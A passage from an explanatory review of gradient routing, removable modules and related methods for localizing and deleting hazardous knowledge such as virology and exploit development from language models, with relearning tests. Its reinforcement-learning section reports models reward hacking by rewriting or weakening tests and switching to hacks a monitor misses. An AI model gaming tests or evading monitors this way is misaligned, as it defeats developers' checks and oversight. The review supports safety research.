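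The researchers also withheld some of the labels to imitate the gaps in real ones. Filtering misses the unlabeled forest stories, so the model trains on them as ordinary stories. Whenever labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the error on forest stories more than filtering did, and the advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. When every forest story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best. In that case, once Cloud and colleagues corrected for general damage to the model, Expand, Route, Ablate did no better than RMU, which distorts a trained model's activations on hazardous text.

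That damage was greater when the researchers routed more data. In one sample, the edited model wrote that the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", omitting the word "tree". A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing performed almost as well after the researchers deleted those neurons, so the routing caused both the forgetting and the damage.

Cloud and colleagues worried that the routed model had only learned to avoid the routed words. They found that in forest stories it predicted those words better than a filtered model did and the other words worse, which counts against this concern. However, a model that writes broken sentences would also predict the other words badly, so the high error on forest stories partly reflects damage to the routed model's general ability.

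In the virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on general web text and then for 20 steps on two documents from a collection of hazardous biology. The table gives the increase in error compared with the model before deletion.

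| Text | Right after deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the reserved neurons at first harmed performance on general text more than on biology, so the model had come to rely on them for more than biology. Performance on general text then recovered almost completely, while performance on biology recovered less, even on words that the researchers had not routed. The remaining gap of about 0.15 is evidence of some selective removal, but how much is hard to judge because the experiment had no filtered model for comparison.

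### Absorption

Deleting the reserved neurons removed much of what the network would otherwise have learned from unlabeled forest stories, even though those stories could update every weight. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which the network tends to learn unlabeled examples of a skill in the region where labeled examples were routed. Labeled examples create useful features in the reserved region, and those features also help predict similar unlabeled examples. This lowers the error on the unlabeled examples, so the rest of the network is under less pressure to learn the same features.

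For example, suppose labeled examples have raised *r* to 0.4 in the three-weight network. An unlabeled exploit example now produces an output of 0.9, which is too low by 0.1 instead of 0.5. All three weights can change, but the general ones move only a fifth as far as they would have without the labeled examples.

The reserved region can also receive a larger share of each update. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input. In a deeper network, the reserved weight's input, *x*₃, would come from earlier reserved neurons that labeled examples have trained to respond to exploits. If *x*₃ grew from 1 to 4, the reserved weight's share of the total change would rise from a quarter to four-sevenths, regardless of the size of the error.

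Absorption depends on the reserved region taking part in predictions on unlabeled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design that sends each story through either a retain module or a forget module. With incomplete labels, DEMix's retain module predicted forest stories better than its forget module did. Unlabeled forest stories went only through the retain module, so that module learned them. The retain module also trained on far more stories, which probably explains part of the difference.

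Another experiment suggests that the labels don't need to cover every form of a skill. The researchers routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Sacramento" and "Los". Adding a constant to the dimension's value made the model write about California and other states. This shows that the model represented related concepts in the chosen dimension, but not that it represented them only there.

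### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) revised the method to limit both the general damage and the leakage into other weights. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves one of the 32 attention heads in every layer and 64 of the MLP neurons (out of 2,048 or 4,096, depending on the model). They divide the training data into three groups.

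| Training data | Prediction uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget | the whole network | reserved only |
| Confidently labeled as retain | the network without its reserved part | general only |
| Unlabeled | the whole network | all |

Training on retain data with the reserved weights switched off prepares the model for their deletion. It also makes the general weights less likely to depend on the reserved ones, as they probably did in the virology experiment.

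The new method masks the gradients of weights instead of those of neuron outputs. Masking the gradient at a neuron's output blocks it from reaching earlier layers, so even the reserved weights there receive a distorted signal. It also leaves the neuron's outgoing weights free to learn from forget examples. Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating every gradient normally and discarding those for the general weights just before the update.

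### Missing labels and leakage

To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its Spanish. When 1 percent of the Spanish stories lacked labels, the routed model had nearly the same error on Spanish as a model trained with all the Spanish stories filtered out. It was slightly worse at English, at about the level that a model trained with 99 percent of the Spanish stories filtered out had reached after 80 percent of its training. But at any given error on English, the routed model had a higher error on Spanish than the partly filtered model, so weaker training alone does not explain its poor Spanish.

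The researchers then varied the share of Spanish stories that had labels and the share of English stories wrongly labeled as Spanish. Routing removed more Spanish than filtering whenever some Spanish stories were unlabeled, and its advantage was greatest when 40 to 80 percent of Spanish stories had labels. Under most conditions routing also gave a higher error on English, though the difference shrank as the labels got worse.

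They also measured how much of the unlabeled Spanish ended up in the general weights:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same error ÷ unlabeled Spanish tokens in the routed run

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two counts, called leakage, was 0.7 percent. For data filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition. Gradient routing's leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent in the 64-million-parameter model with up to 40 percent of the labels missing. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, larger models had lower leakage.

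These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Deleting part of a model can make it assign extremely low probabilities to certain words, which raises the error without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons but not in the leakage measurements. English and Spanish stories also use mostly different words, so they are easier to separate than exploit development and debugging are.

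The bilingual model also provided the most direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without any mask, and measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights relative to the weights' size. Spanish stories mainly affected the reserved weights and English stories the general ones, but the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Since little Spanish leaked into the general weights in practice, they suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The model they measured had already separated the languages, so the result doesn't show how the separation develops when labels are missing.

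### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and routed the articles that an automatic classifier had labeled as biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. Other articles also contain some biology, so the labels were naturally incomplete. The researchers compared routing against two data filters. The weak filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

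They expressed each model's losses as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means an ordinary model could reach the same error with 38 percent less training compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

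The filtered models improved on culture, geography and history because they used the training steps saved by filtering to train on more of that text. Routing made the model slightly worse on those subjects and much worse on the subjects closest to biology. But routing produced a higher error on biology than either filter at any given error on the other subjects. A second experiment, with military and warfare articles as the forget set, showed a similar trade-off.

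All three methods removed nearly all of the biology by this measure, so relearning is a more informative test. The researchers retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology error matched that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
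| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

To check whether the routed model relearned slowly because it was slightly worse in general, Shilov and colleagues also retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match the routed model's error on general subjects. In this comparison, the routed model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. Its biology error fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial. Routing therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering does, and far better than editing the model after training.

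The complete model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. Biology articles could not update the general weights, and the reserved region was too small to make up for it. Shilov and colleagues tried enlarging the region to 256 neurons per layer and letting biology articles update the word embeddings and the MLPs' output weights. This reduced the penalty before deletion to 30 percent, but the penalty after deletion was then only 88 percent, because more of the biology knowledge was stored in weights that the model kept.

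### Routing in finished models

Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the masking rule to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (experts) and a router picks a few for each token. The method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the added experts, and general text updates only the original ones. Additional training objectives teach the router to route the two kinds of text separately.

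Masking alone removed only part of the knowledge, because a model that has already been trained also stores it in many other weights. In Intern-S2, deleting the added experts lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. Deleting an equal number of original experts left it at about 79 percent, so the added experts held relevant knowledge. Applying a light version of RMU to the remaining model then lowered accuracy to 29.6 percent, where guessing would give 25. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions raised it again to 55.0 percent, so RMU had probably only suppressed much of the knowledge outside the added experts. Even so, this was well below the 82.0 percent that a model treated with RMU alone reached after the same fine-tuning.

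The cybersecurity results held up better. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.2 percent, and the score was 27.3 percent after fine-tuning. With RMU alone, fine-tuning raised the score from 27.5 to 40.6 percent. However, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, whereas an attacker would use cybersecurity texts.

Comparing the cleaned model with and without the added experts shows what they contribute. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the experts raised scores on the cybersecurity questions by 18 and 27 points, and on any of four general tests by about 1 point at most. In Gemma 4, they raised scores on both cybersecurity and mathematical word problems by 9.5 points. The deletion in that model scored zero on Quirke's measure of selectivity, although the gap on word problems shrank to 2.2 points after fine-tuning.

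### Routing in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Models sometimes learn to earn rewards in ways the developers didn't intend, such as rewriting a test so that any program passes. This is called reward hacking. Developers can penalize the hacks they detect, but a model may then learn others that go undetected.

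Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing in a toy world of 25 squares, where an agent could walk to a good target or a bad one and the researchers could see which one it had reached only some of the time. They routed the observed episodes to a separate module for each target, then switched off the module for the bad one. With 5 percent of the targets observable, this worked about as well as other methods with 30 percent.

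In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. They freeze a trained model and add two small sets of neurons to every MLP, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, only the set to be deleted learns from it. Both sets learn from all other attempts, including hacks that the monitor misses. The monitor never changes the reward, so fooling it earns no extra reward.

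In the main experiment, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters solved number puzzles by returning a short program and its test. The monitor caught only tests rewritten to pass automatically. Penalizing these hacks eliminated them, but the model learned another hack instead. In about 26 percent of attempts, it removed the test's check on which numbers it had used. With routing, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38 percent of attempts during training. After the deletion, it hacked in 1.6 percent of attempts, compared with 4.7 percent for the starting model. In a version where hacking was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. When the researchers trained both sets of neurons on everything and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22 percent of attempts.

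These results don't show that absorption occurred. In the puzzle experiment, undetectable hacks hardly appeared during training, probably because the model was already earning its reward with detectable ones. Ward and colleagues also distinguish the two effects in the three-weight network. They call the smaller updates "inoculation" and use "absorption" only for the reserved region's larger share of each update. In exploratory tests on small models, update sizes separated less clearly than Shilov and colleagues had found, and Ward and colleagues describe their own evidence for absorption as weak. Roland and colleagues, whose routed modules also outperform filtering when labels are missing, say that absorption still needs direct investigation.

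Reward hacking is largely a disposition, so removing it is easier than removing a skill. Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt told the routed model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while an untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data did so on about 30 percent. But the original weights were frozen, so any ability to cheat that they contained remained. Each method also had only one training run.

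### Routing a composite skill

An exploit write-up may also teach debugging skills that any programmer could use, such as how to follow a program's memory in a debugger. If a strict mask sends the whole document to the reserved region, the general region learns nothing from it, and anything new about debugging is lost when the developer deletes the reserved region. With a looser mask, the general region learns the debugging but also some of the exploit technique. Shilov and colleagues faced the same choice when they let more weights learn from biology articles.

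The loss may be small if the model can learn debugging from other text. In the three-weight network, the general weights already produced 0.5 of the required output, so the reserved weight only had to learn the other 0.5. Similarly, a model that has learned to debug from ordinary code will already predict the debugging passages in an exploit write-up fairly well. The remaining error comes mainly from the specialist steps, so the reserved region would learn those. This depends on having far more ordinary code than exploit text, and on the general region learning to debug before the reserved region does. A rare debugging technique that appears mostly in exploit write-ups would still be learned in the reserved region.

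Labeling smaller pieces of text could help. Cloud and colleagues route individual tokens, so a developer could in principle route only the passages of a write-up that explain how to turn a malfunction into control of the program, and let the rest train the whole model. They caution that labels based on single tokens may not be enough for some skills. The same line of code can be part of a repair or an attack, depending on the surrounding text.

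The experiments so far show damage to neighboring knowledge, as one would expect if the reserved region also stores some of it. Selective Gradient Masking set the model back by 38 percent of its training compute on medicine, chemistry and environment, but by 5 percent on more distant subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the fall in the overall score, although they make up 15 percent of the questions. Ward and colleagues found that the part they deleted contained useful skill. In four of the five further coding task formats they tested, the complete model hacked about as often as the starting model did, but the deletion still lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

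General features can also be enough for a task they were never trained on. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. When they trained the compression only on the digits 5 to 9, it preserved 0 to 4 just as well, with an average error of 0.08 for both groups, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. To separate the groups, the researchers had to combine routing with a penalty that kept most of the 32 numbers near zero. Reconstructions from the half of the numbers reserved for 5 to 9 then had an error of 0.08 for those digits and 0.32 for the others. The researchers call this separation "unnatural" and say it requires heavy regularization. General features might likewise let a model work out some exploits after routing, as they might after filtering.

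Cloud and colleagues nevertheless see overlapping skills as a reason to use routing. A filter for everything useful in making a biological weapon would have to remove much of biology, whereas routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities. They acknowledge that removing an ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing could improve the trade-off. Roland and colleagues are more cautious, saying that it may be impossible for any method to separate skills cleanly when they overlap substantially.

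None of these groups has tested routing on a composite skill while also measuring the skills it is built from. Jin and colleagues come closest, but they test cybersecurity with WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and their general tests include no programming. Roland and colleagues measure how well their models predict cybersecurity papers. Neither task requires writing a working exploit. A suitable experiment would train a model on ordinary code and exploits, routing the exploits to a reserved region, then delete that region and test the model on exploit development, debugging and an equally long harmless programming task.

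Gradient routing could be tested with much less compute on Michaud and colleagues' parity task. The atomic tasks would train the general neurons, and the composite task would train only a few reserved neurons in the last layer. If the reserved neurons learn only the step that combines the atomic answers, deleting them should remove the composite skill and leave the atomic tasks intact. If atomic accuracy also falls, the reserved neurons must be doing part of the atomic calculations. In either case, a network trained only on the atomic tasks would be the fair comparison in a relearning test.

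## Removable modules for whole domains

Gradient routing can reserve a separate region of a network, or module, for each of several sensitive subjects. A vetted laboratory could then use a model with its virology module switched on, while everyone else used it without that module.

### One expert per domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) introduced the design that later methods build on. They divided their training text by source into eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. They replaced the usual MLP in every layer with eight MLPs, called experts, one for each domain. During training, a document's domain label selected one expert to process all its tokens. The domains shared everything else, including the attention heads and the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input).

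To test removal, the researchers disabled each domain's expert in turn and ran the other seven on that domain's text. They compared the results with those of a model trained from scratch without that domain. The table gives some of the perplexities, where higher means worse prediction.

| Domain | All experts | Expert disabled | Never trained on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
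| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| General web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, disabling an expert raised perplexity by 10.3, and never training on the domain raised it by 12.4. Most of what the model had learned from a domain was therefore in that domain's expert. The rest is probably in the shared attention heads and embeddings, which learned from all eight domains, so Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain.

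Strict separation can also hurt performance on domains that overlap with others. In the largest models, using only the labeled expert gave lower perplexity than an ordinary model on computer science papers (12.2 against 13.5) but higher perplexity on Reddit comments (30.6 against 28.4). The researchers suggest that varied domains like Reddit benefit from sharing parameters with the rest of the text. *FlexOlmo* (2025) adds a public expert that the domain experts learn to complement. As expected, removing the news expert made the model worse at generating news.

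### A shared core with small modules

Roland and colleagues combine domain experts with gradient routing in a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer has one large core MLP, which is always on, and a small MLP for each sensitive domain. The layer computes

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*_in)

where *E*₁ is the core MLP, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer sets these switches.

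During training, the label of each batch of text determines which parts of the network make the prediction and which parts learn from it.

| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The core and, with probability *p*_cr, one random module | All the parts that made the prediction |
| Text from domain *i* | The core and module *i* | Module *i* always, and the core with probability *p*_as |

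In the last column, "the core" includes the attention heads, the embeddings and everything else that the domains share. The probability *p*_as controls how often sensitive text may train these shared parts. The other probability, *p*_cr, is there so that the core learns to work both with and without a module.

### Compute ratio

The same reduction in error takes much more training late in a run than early on, so Roland and colleagues convert errors into amounts of training. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its error on each domain about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to these points and use it to calculate

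compute ratio = steps the baseline needed to reach the model's error ÷ steps it needed to reach its own final error

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and its error on virology after *s* steps is 8 × *s*^(−0.1), so its final error is 2.97. The baseline reaches an error of 3.41 after about (8 ÷ 3.41)¹⁰ ≈ 5,000 steps, so another model with that error has a compute ratio of 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.25. Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty is 1 minus this ratio, so a penalty of 38 percent corresponds to a ratio of 0.62.

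On this invented curve, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an error only 7 percent higher than the baseline's, so it does not mean that the model has lost half of a skill. Even perfect removal doesn't give a ratio of zero, because a model that has never seen virology papers can still predict much of their grammar and ordinary vocabulary, so the useful comparison is with a filtered model's ratio.

### Trading isolation against performance

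Roland and colleagues varied the two probabilities in small models trained on children's stories. With *p*_as at 0, stories on a sensitive topic trained only that topic's module. The compute ratio was 0.90 on core text, 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on topics whose module was off. Letting the core learn from sensitive text improved it but made removal less complete. With *p*_as at 1, the three ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Brief fine-tuning on the removed topics then raised the last ratio to 0.97, so almost nothing still depended on the modules.

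The other setting, *p*_cr, works best at middle values. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on its own text with all the modules off, but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on core text. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module. At 1, the core scored 0.79 without a module because it had come to depend on having one.

### Forty-eight story topics

In the main story experiment, the researchers trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module, and the other 44 formed the core. For comparison, the researchers also trained five filtered models, one on the core alone and four on the core plus one of the four topics.

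They also tested four other methods. Two of them start from a model trained only on core text and then fine-tune it on one topic at a time, either by training a LoRA adapter or by updating a full copy of the model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. The last is DEMix. These are the average compute ratios:

| Method | Core | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
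|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the margin of error. MaxEnt looked only slightly worse than the others before fine-tuning, but 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 short passages per topic almost completely restored its performance on the removed topics. DEMix scores lowest on the removed topics because it performs poorly on everything. It has no shared MLP, so each expert had to learn basic English by itself, and the experts for single topics had little text to learn it from.

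The gap between kept and removed topics is small for both GRAM and filtering. Stories about aliens use mostly the same language as other stories, and a model can learn that language from the core. The effect of removal is easier to see in the text the models write. One prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The story still made sense without the module, but the model no longer associated the sound with a spaceship.

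The method also worked with more modules. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, ratios stayed at about 0.9 for kept topics and between 0.65 and 0.74 for removed ones.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of core text, mostly educational web pages, with some code and a small share of general scientific papers. They added four sensitive domains, each with about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total. Three consisted of research papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized or proprietary software. The general papers in the core text had the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a module would have to learn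 its subject and not just the layout of a scientific paper.

Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP and had 49 million parameters. GRAM and LoRA adapters gave results close to those of filtering on core text, kept domains and removed domains. Filtering needed five training runs to cover the five combinations of domains, whereas GRAM and the adapters each used no more computation than one run.

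When the relearning test allowed up to 200 passes over the sample, GRAM, the adapters and filtering all resisted relearning well, while MaxEnt returned nearly to the baseline's level. The test represents an attacker with few resources, since the sample's half a million tokens per domain are only about 1.3 percent of the text a module had trained on.

A module can be partly active. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its domain rose steadily with that number, and performance on core text stayed the same. The core evidently works almost independently of the modules, which is why deleting one does so little damage.

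### Missing labels and combined modules

GRAM had a clear advantage over the other methods when labels were missing. In models with 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabeled half as core text, so the shared weights learned whatever sensitive material it contained. GRAM used all its modules on unlabeled text and trained every part of the network. After deletion, its compute ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on core text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99).

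The researchers attribute this result to absorption, which earlier gradient routing experiments also reported. However, the researchers removed the labels at random. A real classifier would be more likely to miss unusual documents, such as an exploit explained in the comments of an ordinary program. These documents may differ too much from the labeled examples for the module to absorb them.

GRAM's modules can also be used together. With all four switched on, the 800-million-parameter model predicted virology papers as well as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never been trained with all four on. Adding four LoRA adapters together, by contrast, made performance worse in every domain. Four modules that can be switched on or off in any combination give 16 possible versions of a model from one training run.

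### From 50 million to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training data along with the model. At every size, GRAM and LoRA performed close to a filtered model that had kept only virology. The compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning general language, whereas a larger one learns more virology-specific content that core text can't supply.

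Two details make the trend less reassuring. The fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew, so its share of a domain's text fell from about 22 percent for the smallest model to 0.2 percent for the largest. Resistance to relearning may therefore have grown partly because the attack became relatively weaker. The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of the same size, but a developer worried about misuse has to consider absolute ability. In a post about the study, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note that the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the removed domains than the smaller ones.

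In one result at five billion parameters, GRAM was unusually good at the domain it kept. The researchers trace this to a change in how they added up gradients. In most of the smaller models, gradients from core text had leaked into the modules and diluted what the modules learned. Fixing the leak in a 200-million-parameter model raised the ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed the ratio on removed ones (0.70 before and 0.69 after). A module's quality can depend heavily on details of the training code.

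### Adapters on a filtered base

LoRA adapters separate a domain by the order of training. The developer first trains a base model on core text only, then freezes it and trains one adapter for each sensitive domain, with some core text mixed in. Since the base never trained on the labeled sensitive text, deleting the adapter removes as much as filtering does. The adapters in this study were much larger than typical ones. At the 800-million-parameter model scale, they had a rank of about 128 and as many parameters as GRAM's modules.

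This order suits a composite capability because the base can learn the general skills before an adapter trains on any exploit write-ups. However, the base then learns nothing from the write-ups. GRAM can pass some of their general knowledge to the base through *p*_as, but this also passes on some of the sensitive material.

In another experiment, Roland and colleagues swapped the two kinds of module, using LoRA adapters in GRAM and small MLPs on the frozen base. The results changed little, so the training procedure matters more than the kind of module. They consider adapters a strong alternative, particularly when there is little sensitive text to learn.

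### Six million removable sources

A separate module for each domain becomes impractical when there are thousands of domains. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead gave each source of text its own random selection from a common pool of neurons. Their main model had one billion parameters, and each layer had 500 backbone neurons that were always on and 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each of Wikipedia's six million articles had a fixed set of 100 sinks, determined by its title. All the neurons active for an article learned from it, with no gradient masking.

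The separation arises because the neurons face different amounts of interference. The backbone trains on every article, so the next million articles tend to overwrite a fact that appears in only one. An article's sinks train on only about 1 in 80 of the other articles, so they learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, further training does little to store it in the backbone. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the backbone.

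To unlearn an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. The model lost most facts found only in the unlearned article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. These results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as the facts they targeted. On four general benchmarks, the model averaged 56.0 percent, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary transformer.

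Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on general web text and the seven *Harry Potter* books, treating the books as a single source. With that source's sinks off, the model relearned the books about as quickly as a model that had never seen them. A model treated with negative preference optimization, the unlearning method that several localization studies used, recovered within ten steps.

Switching sinks off leaves their weights in the model, so someone with the weights could switch the sinks on again. Setting those weights to zero would prevent this but would also damage other articles that use the same sinks. Deleting one article removes 100 of the 8,000 sinks in each layer, and if the selections are random, deleting 55 articles removes about half of the pool. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for a few large sources but not for thousands of small ones.

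How the developer defines a source also determines what can be removed. If every exploit write-up were its own source, the techniques they share would be learned in the backbone and could not be switched off. If all the write-ups formed one source, those techniques could be stored in its sinks, while debugging knowledge that also appears in ordinary code would be stored in the backbone. This is close to the separation a developer wants, but the experiments removed facts and books, not a skill. The developer would also have to choose the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to preserve the separation when the model is later trained to follow instructions.

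### Experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models contain many experts, but their training doesn't require any one of them to specialize in a subject such as computer security. Training optimizes the router only for accurate predictions and, usually, for using all the experts about equally.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts typically serve many unrelated subjects. For each expert, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted which tokens the router would send to it. They then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

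They suggest that the pressure to use all experts equally is partly responsible. A small batch of training text covers only a few subjects, so a router that has to spread the batch over all the experts must divide each subject among many of them.

Domains are easier to distinguish at the level of neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models and selected the 6.25 percent of expert neurons in each layer that contributed most on a given domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent. The neurons for one domain were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains, so deleting a whole expert would remove parts of several domains.

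Task format also mattered. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared only about 35 percent of their top neurons, so a search that relied on multiple-choice questions about security could miss many of the neurons that a model uses to write an exploit. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) report a related problem in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. Prompts on unrelated subjects can activate nearly the same experts while a model reads them, and the differences appear only when it starts to write.

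Training can make experts specialize more by subject. In *EMO* (2026), Wang, Bhagia and Min required all the tokens in a document to share a limited pool of experts, which the router chose for each document. Groups of experts in the resulting model handled subjects such as health and politics, although the researchers had supplied no subject labels. In a standard model of the same size, with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, the groups handled categories such as prepositions and proper names.

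When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points on questions about that subject, and the new model lost about 1. A more elaborate way of choosing the experts didn't prevent the standard model's drop, so they conclude that a model has to learn this modularity during training. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) also obtained more specialized experts by changing the training objective.

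As with the circuits that Kisako and colleagues tested, this shows that a group of experts is enough to handle a subject but gives less evidence about what deleting the group would do. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off the experts for risky subjects as a future use of their method.

### Text about security and the ability to attack

GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on arXiv papers on security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems. The module's scores measure how well the model predicts the next token of such papers. The results therefore show that a developer can separate the ability to predict a domain's text, but not yet the ability to carry out a task. A model could predict the papers well and still be unable to write a working exploit. It could also learn to write exploits from code and web pages without seeing the papers.

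An example from Roland and colleagues illustrates the difference. Removing a module raised the error mainly on a few specialist words, which in their cybersecurity sentence included "attack", "misclassify" and "instances". That sentence defines the rate at which an attack causes a machine-learning model to misclassify its input, which has little to do with taking control of a program.

The labels also depend on a text's source rather than its subject, so a web page that explains how to exploit a memory error would count as core text and train the shared weights. Comparison with filtered models can't reveal this gap, because they trained on the same web pages. The Lisp module comes closer to a programming skill, since the model had to lose Lisp while keeping other programming languages, but the test measured how well the model predicted code, not whether it could write programs that run.

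The experiments also end before developers would usually train a model to follow instructions and work as an agent. Roland and colleagues say this later training could strengthen or weaken the separation. The question is central for exploit development because a model may learn to plan a long attack and recover from failed attempts largely by practicing tasks. If a developer trains the whole model on such tasks, the core can learn these skills regardless of what the modules contain.

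The researchers' caveat about entangled capabilities also applies to data filtering. Roland and colleagues write in their post that if general biology is too closely related to virology, filtering would be ineffective because the trade-off between the two would be too steep. GRAM aims to reproduce the effect of filtering, so when labels are complete, it can't be expected to separate skills that filtering leaves entangled.

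## Testing whether a removed skill comes back

A model that fails every test of a skill after an edit may still be close to regaining it. The skill can return by unblocking, relearning or rebuilding, and a test that detects one of these can miss the others.

### Unblocking, relearning and rebuilding

Unblocking brings back a skill that the edit only suppressed. Anything that disturbs the block may cause it, even training on unrelated text. Relearning takes only a few examples when the edit destroyed some of the skill's machinery and left the rest, because training has to replace only the missing part. Rebuilding requires no training, because a user puts the missing information in the prompt and the model uses its general skills to do the rest of the task.

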